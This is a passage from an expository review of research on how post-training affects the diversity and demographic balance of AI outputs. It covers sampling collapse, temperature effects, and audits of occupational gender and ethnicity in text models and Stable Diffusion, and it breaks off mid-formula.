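Hu and colleagues used a statistical decomposition to split the average effect of post-training into a gain of 6.46 points, which they attribute to better instruction-following, and a loss of 1.74 points from less spread-out predictions, so tuning helped on balance. They explain the loss by the "mode-seeking" direction of the KL penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues dispute that explanation, and the scores aren't enough to tell who is right.

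The advantage of base models on divisive questions calls for caution because Hu and colleagues measured the two kinds of model differently. They read the base models' predictions from token probabilities but asked the tuned models to state percentages, because each method worked better for that kind of model. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of training with the effect of the measurement method.

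Second, a model can do well on divisive questions without any knowledge of people. Suppose the dataset average in the denominator is 0.3. A model that gives both options 50% would score 100 on a question that splits people evenly and −67 on one where everybody agrees. The best base model scored only 15.9 overall. Some of the base models' success on divisive questions may come from flat, uncertain predictions that happen to be right for those questions.

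### Men and women, from training text to output

Unlike these experiments, *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) counted men and women. It covered 220 occupations and used OLMo 7B, an earlier model in the same open family, whose training text is public. The researchers took up to 100,000 documents per occupation from that text and counted male and female words in sentences that mentioned the job. They then generated over 3 million texts about the same jobs with the base model, the version after supervised fine-tuning and the version after preference tuning. They kept only texts whose gendered words were all male or all female.

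In the training text, female words outnumbered male words for only 28 of the 220 occupations. The base model's texts featured women even less often. Supervised fine-tuning brought the balance closer to even, and after preference tuning women were overrepresented in most occupations. The table shows the distance from an even split, where 0 means equal numbers of men and women and 0.5 means only one sex.

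| Sector | Training text | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Construction and extraction | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Cleaning | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Average over all occupations | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The results for individual sectors point to a general shift towards men in the base model, although the averages suggest that it exaggerated the imbalance in its training text and that post-training undid this. In healthcare support, where women are the large majority of real workers, the base model wrote about men and women almost equally often. The shift towards men therefore looks like exaggeration in construction and like evening out in healthcare. Post-training then shifted the outputs towards women,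 which reduced the imbalance in male-dominated jobs and increased it in female-dominated ones.

Jobs remained segregated by gender after this shift, and the segregation may have grown. The share of women rose from about half to 87% in healthcare support, and from about 7% to 27% in construction. The construction figure assumes that the sector still leaned male after preference tuning, which fits what Thaler and colleagues report about manual work. On that assumption, the gap between the two sectors grew from roughly 45 percentage points to 60.

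The post-training data offer a possible explanation. Gendered words in the supervised examples were 61% male and 39% female, which is more balanced than in the original training text. In the preference data, the average imbalance was 12.8% in the accepted answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. This difference could have moved the model towards women even if it was a side effect of wording and nobody decided to favour them. A reversed majority requires this sort of reward difference.

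But the comparison between stages isn't fully matched. The base model continued unfinished sentences about a worker, while the tuned models answered questions. Thaler and colleagues also discarded texts without gendered words, and tuned models may avoid such words more often for some jobs than for others. By their measure, the sampling setting made little difference to women's share. In their regression, prompt type and sampling together explained less than 3% of the variation, but the data covered 220 very different occupations, so almost any factor other than occupation would look small.

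### Less variety with less stereotyping

A model can lose most of its variety and still divide its characters more evenly between men and women. The entropy of a whole profile is the entropy of the character's sex plus the average entropy of everything else once the sex is settled:

H(profile) = H(sex) + H(everything else | sex)

Suppose a base model makes 13% of its computing workers women, which gives 0.56 bits for sex, and varies names, cities and hobbies enough to add 8 bits, for a total of 8.56. A tuned model that writes equal numbers of men and women has 1 bit for sex, but if it reuses a few names and life stories, the rest might add only 2 bits. The total then falls to 3 bits, even though the split between men and women has become even.

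The measure Karouzos and colleagues used is probably far more sensitive to the repeated life stories than to a change from "he" to "she". Thaler and colleagues counted only the gendered words, so the two sets of results are compatible, though none of these experiments measured both quantities on the same outputs. Each quantity can also move the other way. A model that made every worker in every job a woman would show no variety in sex and no stereotypes about which jobs women do.

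Character names in fiction show how narrow model outputs can become. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected stories from 20 models for *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*. When no corrective method was used, two characters picked at random from the same model's stories shared a first name 7.3% of the time on average, about as often as if the model drew from 14 equally common names. Such habits could also come from sources other than preference tuning. Mozo Quesada and colleagues report that Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's recurring stories about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

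### Stated and sampled distributions

A tuned model that writes only about men in a given job may have lost the information about women's share of that job, or it may have the information and fail to use it. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) separated these possibilities by telling models a biased coin's probability of landing heads and asking them to simulate one flip. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the token for heads should have a probability of 0.7. The models' token probabilities were far from the stated ones, but the same models came much closer when they wrote 30 flips in a row or stated the two percentages.

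Stating the percentages is easy in this test because the prompt already contains them. Meister and colleagues therefore then used survey questions, which require some knowledge of people. They asked five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to predict how groups such as Democrats or women had answered questions about politics, world affairs and books. The table gives the total variation distance between the predicted and real answers.

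| Method | Distance from people's answers |
|---|---|
| Percentages stated by the model | 0.23–0.29 |
| 30 answers written in one sequence | 0.28–0.33 |
| Token probabilities (three models) | 0.46–0.55 |
| Equal probability for every option | 0.36 |
| The group's commonest answer every time | 0.71 |

The stated percentages were more accurate than a uniform guess, and the token probabilities were less accurate. The last row shows the result of always giving each group's most common answer, as calculated from the real survey data. As with the bet on a developer's sex, this is the best guess about any one member of the group, but it was by far the worst description of the group as a whole.

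GPT-4's token probabilities were wrong mostly because they were too sharp. When Meister and colleagues rescaled them with a temperature, their distance from the true distribution fell from 0.55 to 0.27, nearly as low as for the percentages GPT-4 stated. For Llama 3 70B, the distance fell only from 0.50 to 0.47, so its probabilities must have been wrong in other ways too. The sequences of 30 answers are so short that even perfect random draws would miss the true distribution by 0.115.

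The July 2026 study *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* examined this sampling failure more closely, mainly in GPT-4o. Each prompt gave a distribution, such as 70% A and 30% B, and asked for one draw. GPT-4o answered A every time across 200 separate calls, and B every time when the prompt swapped the percentages. Across six distributions that called for more than one answer, the most common answer made up 98.7% of responses on average. One of these distributions gave 1 and 5 a 50% probability each and 2, 3 and 4 a probability of zero. The model correctly avoided 2, 3 and 4, but it answered 1 every time.

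Sampling settings couldn't repair this. For the 70/30 distribution, the log-probabilities of the two answers differed by 14.75, which makes A about 2.5 million times as likely as B. Restoring the right split would require a temperature of about 17 (14.75 divided by log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85). The highest temperature OpenAI allows is 2, which would still leave A about 1,600 times as likely.

Changing the prompt helped little. The study tried seven corrections, such as telling the model about its bias or showing it 20 example draws. The average distance from the target stayed between 0.43 and 0.52, compared with 0.03 when the model listed 20 draws at once or stated the percentages. One correction told the model to pick a random number between 0 and 1 and answer A if it fell below 0.7. This would work if the numbers were random, but the model's numbers all lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always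 answered A.

The same thing happened with opinions when the study asked GPT-4o to answer survey questions as imaginary people, or personas, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The study tested 100 combinations of persona and question, asking each 50 times. In 57 combinations the answer never changed, and in 80 one answer came up more than 90% of the time. Each persona stands for everyone with those six characteristics, and such people disagree with each other, although any one of them would also tend to repeat an answer. Over 100 survey questions, the pooled answers of 100 personas had a distance of 0.46 from the real results, compared with 0.22 for percentages that the model stated in a single call.

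### What post-training contributes to the gap

The July 2026 study compared base models with tuned ones on five stated distributions to find where the failure comes from. The average distance from the target rose from 0.19 to 0.34 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 in Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 in Qwen2.5-7B. The base models also sampled inaccurately, and on a 70/30 split the tuned Llama was closer to the target than its base model. Mistral's developers describe its post-training as supervised fine-tuning without preference tuning, so preference tuning can't be the only cause.

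The base models saw three worked examples in each prompt and the tuned models saw none, which could have affected the result. A second experiment kept the prompt the same and added different fractions of the weight difference between the tuned and base models to the base model. In Qwen2.5, the distance rose from 0.20 with none of the weight difference to 0.46 with all of it, and to 0.52 with 125%. A version of Qwen2.5 given ordinary prediction training on trillions more tokens, mostly computer code, showed no such increase. Together, these results are the best evidence here that training on instructions causes the failure, at least in models of this size.

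In OLMo-2, the generation between OLMo 7B and Olmo 3, the distance grew at every stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference tuning and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. In Olmo 3's Think line, however, Karouzos and colleagues found that nearly all of the loss came in the first stage. The two studies measured different things in different models, and probably no single stage is always responsible.

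Newer and larger models differ a great deal from one another. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls. GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers, and its most common answer, 73, came up 11% of the time. On the five stated distributions, GPT-5.4's average distance was 0.29, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o and 0.47 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of them came close to the target when they listed 20 draws in one reply. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also found that some tuned models give answers that are too varied.

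The lists may be accurate because the model constructs them to fit the distribution. GPT-4o's lists had almost the same order each time, with a correlation of at least 0.97 between calls, which independent draws wouldn't produce. When simulating a fair coin, it mostly alternated heads and tails. A person who asks for 20 developer profiles in one message could therefore get a balanced set from a model that gives the same kind of developer to 20 separate users who each ask for one.

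These tests are very different from ordinary requests. Someone who asks for a story about a nurse doesn't tell the model what share of nurses are men, and the model has to write hundreds of words instead of a single letter. The open-ended questions in the July 2026 study are a little closer to ordinary use. When asked for an occupation or a city of residence, some of the four small tuned models gave a wide range of answers and others gave very few. The collapse in the coin tests shows what can happen when a model is asked for a random draw, but not how often a model that can state nurses' real sex ratio will depart from it in its stories.

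### Why higher temperatures help so little

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in *Sampling More, Getting Less* and found two obstacles to recovering the missing variety by raising the temperature, which evens out the probabilities. First, acceptable tokens don't always rank above unacceptable ones, so no cut-off can keep all the acceptable tokens and drop all the others. Second, a few acceptable tokens hold most of the probability, and the rest lie in a long tail along with a huge number of tokens that make no sense.

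Raising the temperature can add more nonsense than variety because there are so many unlikely tokens. Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 0.94 and "she" 0.05, and 10,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.01 equally. At a temperature of 1, 1% of draws are nonsense. At 1.5, "she" rises to 6.5%, while nonsense rises to 48%. At 2, 89% of draws are nonsense. These numbers are invented, but Banayeeanzade and colleagues observed the same pattern when they asked Olmo-3-7B-Instruct for sequences of random digits. Higher temperatures produced more of the rare sequences, and even more invalid output.

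The losses also multiply over the length of a text. Banayeeanzade and colleagues define diversity as the effective number of valid outputs divided by the number possible, e^H / |V|, where H is the entropy among valid outputs in natural logarithms and |V| is how many valid outputs exist. They prove that if probabilities fall by a constant factor from each token to the next in rank, and nearly all outputs must be valid, then

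diversity ≤ e^(−mc)

where m is the number of points at which the text could validly continue in more than one way. The constant c approaches log 2 as the tolerance for invalid outputs approaches zero. At that limit each such point at least halves the diversity, so a text with ten of them can reach at most about a thousandth of the possible variety. Real distributions only roughly follow the assumed shape.

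Cutting off the tail of a model's token distribution helps when the cut separates valid tokens from invalid ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to name a random US state, and gave the sampler the number of valid tokens at each step but not which ones they were. With a suitable temperature, every state then came up equally often, with no invalid answers. This worked because the model ranked all the valid tokens first, although it gave them very unequal probabilities. The same information was not enough for random digits. Larger models were only slightly better at ranking valid tokens first, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues leave open what causes the ranking errors or the unequal probabilities.

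A character's sex often depends on a choice between two common words that are both likely to rank near the top. A sampler that keeps only the top few tokens could therefore raise the temperature without letting in much nonsense. This is harder with names, because thousands of rare but suitable ones are in the tail of the distribution, mixed with fragments that aren't names.

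## Audits of generated text

An audit needs only the finished model, so researchers can also test commercial products. Comparing checkpoints, by contrast, requires access to a model's intermediate versions, which companies rarely publish.

Most audits of occupations have five steps:

1. Choose a set of occupations and match each one to a category in the labour statistics.
2. Write a prompt that names the occupation but leaves the person's sex and ethnicity open.
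3. Send the prompt many times, each time in a new conversation.
4. Label the sex or ethnicity of each person in the outputs.
5. Compare the shares for each occupation with the official figures.

The sex of a person in generated text can be hard to label. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, inferred it from the main character's name, because a story can have several characters and a first-person narrator may never be called "he" or "she". They checked 3,000 stories by hand and found that 98.77% of the labels were correct. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, used a second language model to label each text. On texts whose prompt had specified the person's sex, its label was correct 90.5% of the time and named the opposite sex 5.5% of the time. Researchers can avoid labelling by making the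 generating model fill in a field for sex, but the model then has to choose one even where it would otherwise not have mentioned it.

Sample sizes also vary widely. Chen and colleagues collected 75 stories per occupation from each model, which gives a standard error of almost 6 percentage points when the true share is 50%. With 10,000 samples, the standard error is half a point. A large sample measures the response to one prompt very precisely but gives no information about how the model would respond to a different one.

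### Early language models

Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, compared GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with US labour data. Their prompts gave the person's sex ("The woman works as a ...") and the model supplied the job, the reverse of later audits. From the answers they calculated women's share of each job. GPT-2's shares were close to the official figures but slightly nearer to an even split. On average, it overstated women's share by 8.7 percentage points in jobs where women were less than a quarter of the workforce, and understated it by 6.5 points where they were more than three quarters.

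In 2023, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on Finnish text also broadly followed Finland's labour statistics when it completed sentences that named someone in a particular job. Neither model had gone through post-training, so both results fit the theory that prediction training itself adds little exaggeration.

However, the reversed prompt hides any general tendency to write about men, because Kirk and colleagues sent equal numbers of prompts about men and women, then rescaled the results to each group's real share of the workforce. When Chen and colleagues let a larger version of GPT-2 generate its own protagonists, 82% were men.

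GPT-2 also concentrated women in a few jobs. Five jobs, led by waitress and nurse, made up 41% of its answers for women, while the five most common jobs among American women account for only 17% of them. A model can therefore get the share of women in each job roughly right and still misrepresent how women are distributed across jobs.

### Four models and 41 occupations

Van der Linden and colleagues tested four more recent models: GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 from China and Mistral-medium from France. They asked for a profile of someone in each of 41 occupations "in the United States", at the default temperature, and compared the results with the Bureau of Labor Statistics averages for 2023. Each profile had to include a name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography. Each model wrote 10,000 profiles per occupation, except DeepSeek, which wrote 1,000. They report a total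 of over 1.5 million profiles, but these sample sizes add up to about 1.27 million.

Most of the models gave nearly all profiles in an occupation the same sex. In the median occupation, the share of profiles with the same sex was 100% for DeepSeek and Mistral-medium, 99% for GPT-4 and 89% for Gemini. The average gender entropy was 0.15 bits for Mistral-medium (equivalent to a split of about 98 to 2), 0.30 for GPT-4 (95 to 5) and 0.45 for Gemini (91 to 9), compared with 0.66 in the workforce (83 to 17).

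Ethnicity was less uniform. With four groups (White, Black, Asian and Hispanic), the maximum entropy is 2 bits, and the workforce averages about 1.3. Gemini came close to the workforce average at 1.26, while the other three models ranged from 0.62 to 0.83. But Gemini's ethnic mix often didn't match the workforce's. It made 99.9% of housekeepers and 96% of cooks Hispanic, and at the median occupation it underrepresented White workers more than any other model did.

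### The regression for shift and exaggeration

Van der Linden and colleagues separate shift from exaggeration by fitting a curve through all the occupations. For women it has the form

model's share = 1 / (1 + exp(−[α + β(x − m)]))

where x is women's real share of an occupation and m is the median of those shares, about 36%. The intercept, α, sets the height of the curve at the median occupation and measures the shift. The slope, β, sets how steeply the curve rises and measures exaggeration.

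For GPT-4, α is −0.13, so the curve gives 47% women in an occupation that is actually 36% women, a shift of 10.7 percentage points towards women. The curve's slope at that point is β × p × (1 − p), where p is the share of women in the model's output. With GPT-4's β of 14.9, the slope is 14.9 × 0.47 × 0.53, or 3.7. Near that point, each additional percentage point of women in the real workforce goes with almost four more in the output.

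The curve has to flatten as it approaches 0% and 100%, which gives it an S shape. GPT-4's curve predicts about 7% women for an occupation that is 20% women, and over 99% for registered nurses, who are 87.3% women. All four models produced an S-shaped curve, though Gemini's was much gentler than the other three. The last column of the table is calculated from the published coefficients.

| | Gender entropy (bits) | Women in an occupation with 36% women | Steepness at that point |
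|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.15–0.30 | 45% | 6.8 |
| Mistral-medium | 0.15 | 43% | 4.8 |
| GPT-4 | 0.30 | 47% | 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.45 | 28% | 1.4 |
| A model matching the workforce | 0.66 | 36% | about 1.3 |

Even a perfect match would score slightly above 1, because this kind of curve can't be a straight line and comes out too steep in the middle. By this measure, Gemini hardly exaggerated the contrast between occupations.

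Van der Linden and colleagues summarise exaggeration with a different number, which is only +0.17 for the four models together and is labelled "small". Judging from the coefficients, this number appears to be the average slope over nearly the whole range of occupations, minus 1. Its maximum is low because a model can't produce fewer than 0% or more than 100% women. Even DeepSeek, whose curve is close to a sudden jump from all men to all women, scores only +0.19.

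The shifts are less certain than they look. They come from a "robust" regression, which gives less weight to occupations with an unusually strong influence on the curve. That regression gives GPT-4's intercept a standard error of 0.006, against 0.226 in the ordinary regression. The smaller error appears to come from counting thousands of profiles of the same occupation as separate evidence about occupations in general. With the larger error, GPT-4's shift could be anything from about zero to 22 points. The robust regression puts Gemini 7.6 points below the workforce figure, while the ordinary one puts it about 1 point above.

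### Averages and the median occupation

The audit's simple averages and regression estimates sometimes disagree. On average across occupations, the models modestly overrepresented women. But the regression for all four models together put women 6.1 points below their real share at the median occupation, even though the separate estimates for three of the four models were above it. Very large surpluses of women in some occupations raise the average, while the regression describes a typical occupation. Neither figure alone is enough to determine whether the models overrepresent women.

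The same difference appears for ethnicity. The table gives the gap between the four models combined and the workforce, in percentage points.

| Group | Average across occupations | Regression at the median occupation |
|---|---|---|
| White | −31 | −32.1 |
| Black | −9 | −10.8 |
| Hispanic | +17 | +9.4 |
| Asian | +12 | +3.4 |

The average for Asian workers is high partly because of a few extreme cases. The share of biologists who were Asian was 87 percentage points above the real figure in Mistral-medium's output, and the share of librarians who were Asian was 82 points too high in DeepSeek's. At the median occupation, Gemini overrepresented Asian workers and the other three models slightly underrepresented them.

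The models generated almost no Black workers. The combined regression implies that they made about 0.3% of workers Black in an occupation where the real share is about 11%. Exceptions such as GPT-4's security guards and bus drivers were rare. This shortfall of 11 points removes nearly the whole group, though it is smaller than the 32-point gap for White workers. The curve for Black workers is also flatter than in reality, which formally counts as *reduced* stereotyping in the regression. Van der Linden and colleagues rightly reject that reading, since the share of Black workers can't vary much between occupations if they are missing from nearly all of them.

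Part of the White shortfall may come from the labels. The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats Hispanic as an ethnicity that can overlap with race, so it counts many workers as both Hispanic and White. The models could also give more than one label, but did so in fewer than 1% of profiles. A model that matched the workforce but labelled such people only as Hispanic would appear to have too few White workers. The four averages in the table add up to −11 instead of zero, which suggests that labelling could explain roughly 11 points of the 31-point shortfall. It doesn't explain why the Hispanic share of housekeepers was about 48 points too high across the four models.

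### Reversed majorities

In 27 of the 164 combinations of occupation and model, the majority sex in the profiles was the minority sex in the workforce. Twenty of these reversals were towards women and seven towards men. Gemini had ten, more than any other model. For example, women made up 85% of its software developers, against 20% in the workforce, and 78% of its engineers, against 15%.

The reversal for chefs is more informative than the one for doctors. Three of the four models made women the majority of doctors, but women are 46% of real doctors, so a model that gives nearly every doctor the same sex needs only a slight lean towards women to reverse the majority. Only 23% of real chefs are women, but women were the majority of chefs in all four models, with shares from 59% to 100%.

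Exaggeration alone can't produce such results, because it would have made the chefs nearly all men. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that companies overcorrected for stereotypes, and they connect Gemini's reversals to Google's efforts to make its outputs more diverse. Their explanation is plausible, but an audit of finished models can't confirm it.

The format of the profiles might also have contributed, because the name came first in the list of fields and gender came third. If a model wrote the fields in that order, one very common woman's name could have reversed the majority, as in the constructed example of "Sarah". Putting the gender field first and comparing the results would test this.

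Gemini's reversals also help explain its odd regression results. It had the most reversals towards women in male-dominated professions, yet its shift at the median occupation was negative. A curve fitted across all 41 occupations can miss large errors in a few of them, particularly if the method gives those occupations less weight.

The models exaggerated the gender split between occupations but almost eliminated the pay gap within them. Across the occupations with usable data, American men earn a median of $7,592 more than women in the same job. In the generated text, the median gap was zero for three of the four models and $750 for Gemini. The comparison covers only occupations for which a model wrote about both men and women, at most 24 per model.

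### More women in most jobs, but not in manual trades

Chen and colleagues avoided the forced gender field by asking models for the opening of a story whose main character has a given occupation. They collected stories about 106 occupations from each of ten models, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini and Google's open model Gemma. Women typically made up 65% to just over 80% of a model's main characters. At least 80% of the characters were women in 35 occupations, and at least 80% were men in only five. Averaged over occupations, each model's share of men was 14 to 29 percentage points below the real share.

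They also ranked the occupations from most male to most female and compared each model's ranking with two others, one from labour statistics and one from a 2003 study in which people rated how male or female each job seemed. They measured agreement with *Kendall's tau*, the share of occupation pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

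All ten models came closer to people's ratings than to the labour statistics, by 0.03 to 0.12. GPT-4o, for example, scored 0.57 against the ratings and 0.54 against the statistics. A general shift towards women does not change the order of the jobs, so the models could write about far more women and still portray the same jobs as the most masculine.

This is some evidence that models follow beliefs about jobs more than the jobs' real composition. But the gap is small, and the job categories may explain part of it. The ratings treat writers and authors separately, while the labour statistics give one figure for both. A ranking with fewer distinctions would probably match any model's ranking less closely.

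Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025), in *More of the Same*, found a similar surplus of women in biographies and personas for 63 occupations. The surplus was larger in GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 than in the older GPT-3.5. Women's share increased in occupations that already had a female majority and in many with a male majority, but it hardly changed for plumbers, carpenters, technicians and janitors. Non-binary people never appeared in the texts from GPT-3.5 or Llama.

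Van der Linden and colleagues likewise found that their models most overrepresented men in manual jobs such as truck driver, construction worker and electrician. As with OLMo 7B after preference tuning, more women overall did not mean that jobs were less divided by sex.

Mickel and colleagues then asked whether the models describe men and women differently. For prompts that left sex open, they found the words that distinguished women from men within each occupation, and compared them with the distinguishing words from prompts that specified a man or a woman. They represented the words as vectors and measured the distance from each word in one set to the most similar word in the other. When a model chose the sex itself, its descriptions of women were closer in wording to the descriptions of women it wrote on request than to its descriptions of men, and the same pattern held for men. The difference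 was statistically significant in all three models.

That result alone doesn't show stereotyping, because the texts could describe men and women differently in harmless ways. Mickel and colleagues also examined the words and linked many of them to stereotypes and other harms, which is a matter of interpretation. Their comparison leaves out occupations in which either sex accounted for less than 10% of the texts, including those where a model almost never wrote about one sex.

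### The same pattern across training stages

Chen and colleagues attribute the surplus of women to post-training, citing the contrast between GPT-4o and GPT-2. But those models differ in many other ways, including size and training text. Gadhia and colleagues provide better evidence, because they audited a single model, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, at four stages of training. They sampled stories at four temperatures about workers in 15 occupations and compared the results with the 2025 labour statistics.

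Post-training raised the odds that a character was a woman. Compared with the base model, the odds were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference tuning and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. For example, odds 3.14 times as high would raise the share of women among characters in an occupation from 20% to 44%. The increase over the base model is clear, but the evidence that each stage added to it is weaker because the three stages' uncertainty ranges overlap heavily. The base model also had a different kind of prompt, a first-person description to continue, which could account for part of the first increase.

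Across all stages combined, the odds of a female character were still more than a thousand times as high for a secretary as for a carpenter. The models overrepresented women relative to workforce figures in all but the most male-dominated occupations.

The Olmo 3 base model overrepresented women in nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues first considered, whereas the base model of the older OLMo 7B leaned towards men. Post-training increased this overrepresentation in Olmo 3. The examples used for supervised fine-tuning do little to explain the increase. They contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and where they mentioned the 15 occupations, the person was usually a man.

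Gadhia and colleagues also tested stories in which the prompt fixed the character's sex. After post-training, stories about men became 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations more varied in content. Stories about women became 0.27 standard deviations more varied after supervised fine-tuning, but the increase was not significant at later stages. Karouzos and colleagues, by contrast, found that the Olmo 3 base model wrote much more varied stories than the tuned versions. These results may conflict because the prompt for the base model was unusual, so it is safer to compare stories about men with stories about women than to compare either with the base model's stories.

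### Patients

Medical textbook cases are supposed to teach who gets a disease, so the wrong mix of patients can make them inaccurate. *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases in health care* (Zack, Lehman and colleagues, 2024) compared the race and sex of patients GPT-4 invented for particular diagnoses with estimates for real US patients. GPT-4's cases exaggerated the typical patient and did not reflect how varied real patients are. Stereotypes about a patient's race or sex also influenced the diagnoses GPT-4 suggested for standard cases.

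Suppose men are 40% of the people with a disease but only 5% of the patients in the practice cases a model writes. A student who knew how common the disease was overall, but learned its sex ratio from these cases, would underestimate a man's risk by a factor of eight. An even split would also mislead the student, though much less, by making the disease seem equally common in both sexes.

The right reference distribution here is the mix of people who have the disease, rather than the mix in the general population or in one hospital that mainly treats one community. The study is good evidence that a capable model can make this error, but because GPT-4 is several generations old, it provides little evidence of how often current models do.

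### Prompts, categories and newer models

Van der Linden and colleagues used a single prompt throughout. They cite earlier research in which small changes of wording altered the results, and they propose comparing requests for "a typical" engineer with requests for "a random" one. The two requests could reasonably produce different profiles, and a request for "a profile" could mean either.

Prompt details that seem irrelevant can also affect audit results. In the stories that Gadhia and colleagues collected, giving the character a university degree doubled the odds that the character was a woman. This isn't necessarily an error, since the mix of men and women among graduates in an occupation can differ from the mix among its other workers. But it means that an audit result depends on the whole prompt, not just the job title.

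Audits that require a model to fill in demographic fields can also create the choice they then measure. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) compared prompts that required a gender, race, religion and sexual orientation for each character with prompts that required none of these. The results differed, and the differences depended on the model and the attribute. Without the required fields, gender was the only attribute they could compare across all six models. Many ordinary stories presumably never mention a character's religion or race, so results from prompts with required fields may not apply to them.

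Their models were also newer than those in the other audits and included GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Women made up 77% to 100% of the US chief executives these models invented, against 33% in the labour statistics, so models newer than the GPT-4 generation can still turn a real male majority into a female one. But that result covers one occupation, with 30 characters per model. By contrast, some of the model versions that van der Linden and colleagues tested are no longer available, and their exact percentages are best read as describing past models.

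Most of these audits also use American categories, but *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* compared more than 7,200 GPT-4 Turbo stories about weddings and other life events in India with the Indian census. The model overrepresented the dominant religious and caste groups, even when the prompts encouraged diversity. The AI testing company Giskard (2026) examined 650,000 stories from 23 models in ten languages and found that over 1,500 associations between social traits were too common. It asked people to judge how harmful these associations were.

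Even so, open-ended audits are probably more informative than the short tests that many bias benchmarks use, such as questions about whom an ambiguous pronoun refers to. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) examined whether results from such benchmarks still hold when a model writes longer answers. They call testing with these longer answers RUTEd evaluation, for "Realistic Use and Tangible Effects".

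An earlier version of *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared three short tests of gender and occupation with three realistic tasks across seven models. The realistic tasks were writing children's bedtime stories, personas of a product's users, and exercises for people learning English. Results on the short tests did not predict results on the realistic tasks. The least biased model on a short test was also the least biased on a realistic task no more often than chance, or about one time in seven.

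Seven models are too few to rule out a weak relationship, but the result is a good reason not to trust a short test as a substitute for the task that matters. The same caution applies to the audits. A company that wants to know who appears in its bedtime stories should count the characters in those stories, because a persona audit could give a different answer.

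## Audits of image generators and the Gemini episode

Image generators have to specify details that a text model could leave out. A written story can leave a nurse's sex and ethnicity unmentioned, but a photograph of a nurse nearly always suggests both.

### Four versions of Stable Diffusion

In September 2026, *Newer Is Not Fairer* compared four versions of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations, ten it classed as historically male and ten as historically female. The researchers generated 100 images per occupation and version, using five prompts such as "a headshot of a firefighter". They used a face-analysis program, DeepFace, to label each person as a man or a woman, and compared the results with US labour statistics for 2023. The workforce row is calculated from the audit's reference figures.

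| | Women in all images | Average shortfall of women (points) | Shortfall in historically female jobs (points) | Average distance from an even split (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 23% | 27.1 | 41.1 | 28.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 23% | 27.6 | 39.8 | 31.5 |
| SDXL | 19% | 31.2 | 45.9 | 32.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 30% | 20.4 | 26.0 | 29.1 |
| US workforce | 50% | 0 | 0 | 31.0 |

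The average shortfall across all 20 occupations ranged from 20 to 31 percentage points. (The abstract gives 20 to 46, but the 46 is SDXL's result for historically female jobs alone.) Some individual shortfalls were much larger. Women made up 1–18% of the generated scientists, compared with 48% in the labour statistics, and only 17% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's teachers were women, compared with 74% in the statistics.

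Most of the gap that the audit calls "amplification" is a shift towards men. Women hold 20% of the real jobs in the historically male group but appeared in roughly 3–7% of the images. They hold 81% of the jobs in the historically female group but appeared in 35–55% of the images. The two groups are therefore 61 points apart in the workforce but only 32 to 50 points apart in the images, so the generators divide jobs by sex less sharply than the labour market does, even though they show far too few women. Recent text models, by contrast, tend to add women overall while keeping the division between jobs.

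Newer versions did not improve steadily. SDXL was worse than both of its predecessors, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium was better than SDXL. Even the newest version showed 98% of pilots as men, compared with 91% in the workforce and 80–88% in earlier versions.

Whether the newest version is fairer than the oldest depends on the measure. Its shortfall of women is smaller (20.4 points against 27.1), but its average distance from an even split, which the audit uses as a "stereotype score", is about the same. An even split is the ideal under that score, so a generator that matched the workforce exactly would score 31.0, worse than Stable Diffusion 1.5.

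The audit also concludes that newer versions respond more to the wording of the prompt. The evidence for this is weak because each prompt produced only 20 images per occupation. Chance alone would make the share of men vary between prompts with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points if the true share were 50%, and about 5 points if it were 95%. The reported averages are 9.6 to 13.3 points, so noise could account for much of the variation.

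### Thirteen commercial models

The Stable Diffusion versions are open models that people can run on their own computers. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* tested commercial products in July 2025, sending each the same 75 prompts: 25 for male-dominated jobs, 25 for female-dominated jobs and 25 for jobs without a strong stereotype. Its amplification score is

(d_M / d_L − 1) × 100

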